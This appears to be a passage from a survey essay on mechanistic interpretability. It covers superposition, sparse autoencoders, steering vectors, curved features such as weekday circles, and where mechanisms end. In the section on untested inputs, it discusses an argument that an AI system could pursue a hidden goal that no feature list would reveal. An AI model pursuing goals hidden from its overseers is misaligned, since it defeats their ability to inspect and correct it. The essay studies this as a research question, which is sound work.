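Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects the residual stream, but not the neurons, to hold extra features along nearly perpendicular directions. Her claim is about well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity would not need to compress anything. She gives four reasons for her view.

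One argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the toy model, the ReLU removes small false signals, and neurons could do the same for signals from a crowded stream. If the neurons were crowded too, they would pass more false signals to the next layer.

She also thinks the residual stream needs much more compression. All the layers write to the same stream, so a 32-layer model with the usual four neurons per dimension in each layer has 128 neurons for every dimension of the stream. The neurons' output vectors therefore have to overlap, even though each neuron can have its own axis to itself.

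A network could correct the errors that shared neurons cause. One of the networks trained by Elhage and colleagues did this by using a second neuron to cancel a false output. Linsefors suspects this is rarely worthwhile, and it does use up some of the neurons that sharing was supposed to save. Experiments with small networks give her some support, since *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced one apparent success to an accident of the setup. But networks did share neurons when large errors were penalized more heavily, so the answer may depend on the training objective. Language models are trained on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token, which also heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

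Her remaining reason is that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were shared among a larger number of computations, one would expect more parts than neurons. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small model and a decomposition that loses some of the model's performance.

Even if she is right, neurons may not be readable, because a layer with fewer features than neurons can still spread each feature over many neurons, as in the rotated example with two neurons and two features. If correct, her position rules out one obstacle to reading neurons, but experiments like those of Tigges and colleagues are needed to show whether others remain.

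It also raises the question of how a model can know more facts than it has neurons, which Linsefors takes up herself. The findings on facts suggest that a model could represent many facts through different combinations of the same general neurons, with several neurons each contributing a little to an answer. Whether to call this superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature, as it did for the four neurons that encoded sixteen items in binary.

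### Where they disagree

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither side disputes that some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, or that small networks trained on sparse artificial features store more features than they have dimensions. There is also good evidence that a few hundred neurons can control a particular choice, and SAE users themselves documented absorption and reconstruction errors.

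The dispute is about why neurons have several meanings, and whether neurons or learned directions are the better units for explaining a network. The first question is about how networks develop, so training histories should help to settle it. The answer to the second depends partly on the purpose. There is good reason to start with neurons when tracing an MLP layer exactly, but the residual stream has no neurons to read when looking for a concept there.

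Researchers also disagree about how much readable neurons would achieve. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to the news article on the essay. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is correct, because labelling every neuron would fall far short of explaining what a million of them compute together.

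### What would remain of the earlier problems

If most neurons turned out to be readable, researchers would no longer have to recover hidden feature directions inside MLP layers, because the neuron axes would already provide them. Random starts, local optima and the choice of dictionary size would stop mattering there. Researchers would still have to find feature directions in attention layers, which have no neurons, and in the residual stream. The stream is exactly the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention layers and neurons so far, but in a large model that sum could have a million terms.

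If neurons were readable, feature splitting would mostly disappear as an artifact, since nobody chooses the number of neurons after training. Networks themselves would still show something like it. Cammarata's small image models had one neuron for cars and his large ones had several, much as small and large SAEs do, but in his models the network itself made the finer distinction.

Absorption would change in a similar way. No sparsity penalty would push a neuron not to fire on "short", and if it didn't fire, the description of the neuron would be incomplete, but there would be no separate latent that misrepresented the network. Using the neuron as a detector would be just as dangerous, because a neuron for poisons that never fires on one particular poison would miss it whether or not the neuron represents the network accurately.

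MLP layers would have no reconstruction error, because a complete list of a layer's activations leaves nothing out. People would still have to ignore most of those activations to make an explanation short enough to read, and the 2.9% rise in the loss measures what they would give up. The poles that nobody understands would be another kind of dark matter. Olah's worry about very rare features would also still partly apply. If a model represents a small coffee shop through a combination of general neurons, reading those neurons one at a time may never reveal that the model has information about the shop.

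Neurons would come closer to being canonical units than latents have. The list of neurons in a given network is unique, and it is complete for the MLP layers. It is not fully atomic, because some neurons have several modes. It also does not show which units the network would share with a second one trained from a different random start. Anyone who hopes to interpret a model once and reuse the results on its successor still needs that information.

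Even if neurons were readable, the problem of interference weights would remain almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues point out that even perfect features would have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. The same is true of perfect neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between their top 1,000 neurons to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Some connections could be accidents of overlapping directions, and clear labels on the neurons at both ends don't show which ones are. A partial check is to see whether the two ends are ever active together. Many connections between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku failed this check, going unused over millions of tokens.

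## Interpretability questions that still lack a concept

Researchers can investigate whether a connection between two neurons is an accident of overlapping directions because they know what interference is and how to measure its effect. Four other questions keep coming up in work on neurons and SAEs, but they lack a comparable concept. What makes a direction belong to the network? What is the unit when a feature is curved? Where does one mechanism end and another begin? When does an explanation cover untested inputs? To state a problem, researchers need an agreed term, a quantity to measure and a result that would count as an answer, and each of these questions lacks at least one.

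### Directions that work and directions the network uses

Researchers often try to show that a direction means something by *steering*, which involves adding a vector to a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Even if the vector makes the model's answers gloomier, the network may not use that direction to represent gloom.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a good reason to resist that conclusion. Hewitt used gradient descent to find steering vectors that made the model give the responses he wanted, with a penalty on how far the model's predictions changed. One vector, added at four different lengths, steered the model towards a different task at each length and towards none of the other three. One of the four tasks was writing in a negative tone. He also found two vectors that each steered well for its own task, but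 whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector should mean more of the same feature, and the sum of two vectors should mean that both features are present. Neither was true here, but even a simple network can behave this way. Suppose a vector has length s, one neuron computes ReLU(s − 1) and another computes ReLU(s − 2). A later neuron subtracts twice the second result from the first and applies a ReLU. At s = 2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the later neuron outputs 1, and at s = 3 these values are swapped. The same direction therefore has different effects at lengths 2 and 3. A large model has many neurons after the point where the vector goes in, so gradient descent can probably make use of many such switches.

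One reply is that the network may never produce these vectors itself. The hypothesis is about how a network represents things when it processes text, and it needn't hold for every vector an optimiser can construct. Hewitt expected this reply but doesn't accept it. He sees no reason to call his vectors less natural than an SAE's directions or a difference of means (the average activation vector for texts with some property minus the average for texts without it). Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better than either. He challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He thinks such a definition may well exist.

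Researchers haven't agreed on what it would mean for a vector to be the network's own, so they can't yet ask whether a particular vector is. They can already measure whether a vector, at a certain length, changes a model's output on a certain set of prompts.

One could start from Garg and colleagues' distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility. If a network represents a feature linearly, changing the activations along a direction changes the network's behaviour accordingly. If the feature is linearly accessible, a linear probe and the next layer can both read it. Steering tests for linear representation, and probing tests for linear accessibility. A stricter definition could require that the network writes along the direction when the property is present, and that later layers read it there. Bricken and colleagues checked something like this for their Arabic latent.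 Hewitt's four-task vector would have trouble meeting this definition, because no single property corresponds to it.

Another option is to count only the lengths and combinations of vectors that occur while a network processes ordinary text. This would exclude a vector that does something strange only at lengths the network never uses, but it might also exclude many SAE directions, which rarely occur alone. The hypothesis would still not hold everywhere. Hewitt cites work by Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks had learned onion-like representations, which depend on a vector's size as well as its direction. These representations arose without anyone optimising a vector to produce them.

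*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) approaches the problem through statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also want to know whether a question is *identifiable*, meaning roughly that enough data would single out one answer.

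For a steering vector, the alternative would be that the optimiser found a direction that happens to activate the right neurons. This proposal seems the most promising because it would force both sides to make predictions. But the side that believes in natural features still has to state what its claim predicts, so Hewitt's challenge remains. He concludes that people should rely less on intuitions about linearity and more on thorough tests of each intervention, though he doesn't deny that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure.

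### Counting features that curve

Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. This is a milder departure from the hypothesis, because the circle lies in a plane that a linear probe can find. But a plane spans two directions, so researchers still have to decide whether the circle is one feature, two or seven.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude were independent, for example, a representation of both would count as two features. A feature with one axis for each dog breed would also split, because a dog has only one breed. A feature that cannot be split this way is *irreducible* and counts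 as one unit.

A circle passes this test. Since x² + y² = 1, knowing x determines y except for its sign, so the two coordinates aren't independent. Rotating the axes doesn't change the equation, so the rotated coordinates aren't independent either. Neither coordinate stays at zero while the other varies.

Real activations are messier, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates, at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin straight band. They grouped the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each one. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

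They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did much better with months. They next moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. They also tried points all over the plane in Mistral and found that the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 right, so a model can have a representation without being able to do arithmetic with it.

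For a particular candidate, researchers have a defined term, a score and an experiment that could have failed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has weaknesses. It is purely statistical, so it doesn't depend on what the network does with the feature, and in practice it gives a degree of reducibility instead of a yes or no. They also don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

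A study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how hard it is to count such units. Old emails and some source code have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them must keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a linear probe could predict this number very well (R² = 0.985). But the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions, so the model does not store the number along a single direction.

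A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 character counts apart, and a separate dimension for each count would waste space. A curve avoids both problems, and an attention head rotates it so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, which a model couldn't achieve by stretching or shifting a straight line.

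How many features is this? The study supports at least four answers.

| What one counts | Number | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that follow the character count | 10 | The dictionary, and how smoothly a latent has to respond |
| Dimensions that the curve occupies | 6 | How much of the variation they must capture (here 95%) |
| Quantities that change along the curve | 1 | Identifying the right quantity |
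| Probes, one for each count | 150 | The range of counts that the researchers chose |

Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing and use both. That is reasonable for explaining how the model breaks lines, but the superposition hypothesis compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, so it matters whether one counts latents or curves. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions represents 100 quantities, each as a curve in its own six dimensions, with ten latents along it. Someone who counted latents would find 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and infer superposition. But the curves need only 600 dimensions, so they could all fit at right angles to one another, without interference.

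Engels and colleagues revised the hypothesis to allow for this. They treat an activation vector as a sum of many irreducible features, each in a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. One would then add up the dimensions of all the features and compare the total with the dimension of the activation space. No one can do that for a language model yet, because it requires the full list of features and their shapes.

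Finding the shapes is easiest when the researcher already knows which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts more complex than a count. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a way to search without labels by grouping latents by how their activity is related, then examining the space each group spans. This method found several curved families in Llama 3.1 8B, though its developers expect purpose-built designs to work better. Looking at groups also avoids relying on automatic descriptions of individual latents, which often missed the latents' role in counting when T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the counting study on other models.

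This question is the closest of the four to being statable. Researchers can test whether a given cluster is one unit, but the number of units in a whole model still depends on how they form the clusters and which text they use, much as the search for canonical units depends on the SAE.

### Where one mechanism ends

Even a perfect list of units wouldn't show which of them work together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the network's natural parts, and say that current methods for finding better ones lack solid theoretical foundations.

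The line-breaking study illustrates the difficulty. Five attention heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight line, and these add up to a curve. Those heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises it to 0.97. Several later heads compare the count with the line width, each at a different offset. For one of them, its output alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together the heads cover the whole range. The experiments give no reason to prefer describing all this as a single mechanism for breaking lines, as two mechanisms that count and compare, or as a dozen or more that each belong to one head.

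Researchers can measure whether a proposed set of parts is enough for a particular behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement with a faithfulness score. But the researcher has already drawn the mechanism's boundary by choosing the task. Some of the neurons that help the model choose "are" over "is" may also help it choose "were" over "was". Researchers can't tell from the score whether the model has two mechanisms with shared parts or one mechanism with two uses.

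*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete during training and gradient descent selects among them. This picture gave very different predictions depending on what counted as a circuit and what counted as its environment. Drawing these boundaries had seemed like an implementation detail, but most of the confusion turned out to be about where to draw them. The essay concludes that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation, meaning an account of what kinds of things a network's computation consists of.

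It also outlines a possible definition, which the author calls incomplete. The definition works backwards from selection, looking for parts that training preserves or removes together. This can be measured, at least in models with saved copies from different stages of training. A likely difficulty is that training could strengthen two separate mechanisms together just because the same texts require both. Training on old emails, for example, would reward a model both for counting characters and for recognising the usual sign-off.

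Parameter decomposition offers a different criterion, which counts parts as separate if we can remove the unneeded ones in any combination. This criterion is at least precise. The two criteria could easily conflict, since training might build two parts together even if we can later remove them separately.

It may also be a mistake to expect one correct set of boundaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats this as an open philosophical question, along with what decomposition is and what makes a mechanistic explanation good. Researchers can currently test a boundary proposed for a particular purpose, but they haven't agreed on what result would show that it is in the wrong place. This makes the question harder to state than the one about curved features.

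### Inputs nobody has tried

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". This standard is demanding because even a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the size Turner and colleagues used for their tiny model, allows about 10⁷² different prompts of 20 tokens.

Testing an explanation on a sample of inputs shows only how well it works on similar inputs. If an explanation correctly predicts what a model does on 3,000 random texts, one can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on fewer than about one in a thousand texts of that kind. But this gives no assurance about a prompt written to make the model misbehave. That is a good reason to use the unusual test texts that testingthewaters proposed, which also include system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training.

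Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of features, which one could check instead of testing every input. People call this plan *enumerative safety*. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind argued against relying on it. He accepts that networks represent many interesting properties as directions, but the plan needs the much stronger assumptions that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has a meaning people can understand by itself.

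A direction might work like a loop counter in a computer program, which has a clear function but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked at the texts where the direction is active would probably not learn what it is for.

More seriously, a system may know something without representing it separately. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge *tacit*. Suppose a chess player decides how to move a knight by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to work out the knight's move on that picture, which is nearly the same problem. If that required another picture, the chain would never end, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to move knights correctly. Smith also describes the chess program AlphaZero choosing one move over another because a long search through possible continuations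 favoured it, in which case the reason for the choice may not be a feature anywhere in the system.

An AI system could pursue a goal without representing it, much as bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, though presumably nothing inside them represents reproduction as an aim. In that case, even a search through all of the system's features could miss the goal.

The chess example is a bigger problem for lists of features than for interpretability in general. One could explain the move by recording the positions the program examined and how it valued them, although the record would be long. Smith also says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. The plan needed a complete list of features to be enough to rule out hidden goals of this kind. Smith's argument shows that it wouldn't be, though it doesn't show that language models have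 such goals.

His comments on a latent for Arabic apply directly to untested inputs. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic latent doesn't explain how the latent recognises it. The latent might detect only the alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. These two kinds of latent would behave alike on most Arabic text but could differ on Arabic written in Latin letters.

One reader asked how to distinguish a network that doesn't work through features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the weekday circles as evidence against its one-dimensional form. He also thought defenders could always save the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident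 and should have titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He thinks the endless chain refutes any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has its own meaning. He finds it more defensible, though still doubtful, that directions are the main format in which networks compute, whatever those directions mean. He says far fewer researchers now hold the view he was attacking.

Researchers can test how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour on a specified kind of input, and whether it does better than a specified alternative, such as a guess from reading the prompt. They can also search for inputs on which the explanation fails, which is a harder test than sampling. But they don't know how long to search, and a longer search can find far worse failures, as it did for VPD. The statistical approach of Méloux and colleagues wouldn't solve this problem, because its estimates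 of uncertainty hold only relative to an assumed statistical model, which a new kind of input may not fit. The missing concept is a measure of completeness that doesn't depend on which inputs people thought to try.

### Concepts or experiments?

It may be impossible to identify a missing concept before finding it. Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 and Olah and colleagues gave it its current meaning in 2020, but the measurements came only in 2022. Someone listing missing concepts in 2019 would probably have asked for a better definition of what a neuron means, rather than asked how many sparse features fit into a few dimensions. The four questions here may look just as badly chosen in a few years. For example, mechanisms may have boundaries only relative to a purpose, in which case researchers should drop the question of where they end.

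But someone can notice that a question isn't well defined without knowing how to fix it. Ian Goodfellow was correct that interpretability lacked the right definitions, and he didn't need to know about superposition to say so. Hewitt can likewise say what a definition of "natural" would have to do without having one. The objection is therefore a good reason not to predict what the missing concepts will look like, but a weaker reason to doubt that something is missing.

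Others would say the field needs experiments more than concepts. Cammarata calls for "rapid normal science" on neurons and circuits. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its shift from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback.

The history of curved features gives this view some support, because a better concept came out of an experiment. People had often treated the linear representation hypothesis as a single claim. According to Engels and colleagues, discussion of an early version of their paper led to a consensus that the hypothesis contained two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that activation vectors are sparse sums of features.

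The line-breaking study is less clear-cut. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without looking at dictionary features, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. More experiments on those quantities wouldn't have helped much. A different experiment, using a dictionary, did help, and dictionaries of that kind draw heavily on the idea of superposition.

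More experiments would probably help most with curved features, which researchers have defined but examined in only a few cases. They would help less with the dispute about steering vectors, because people who consider Hewitt's vectors unnatural could give the same reply even if he found one that worked for ten tasks.

A team that wants practical results can often do without answers to the first three questions. A probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows whether its direction is natural, how many features it mixes together, or where the mechanism behind it ends. But the team can't avoid the fourth question, because calling a probe reliable means claiming that it will work on requests nobody has sent yet.
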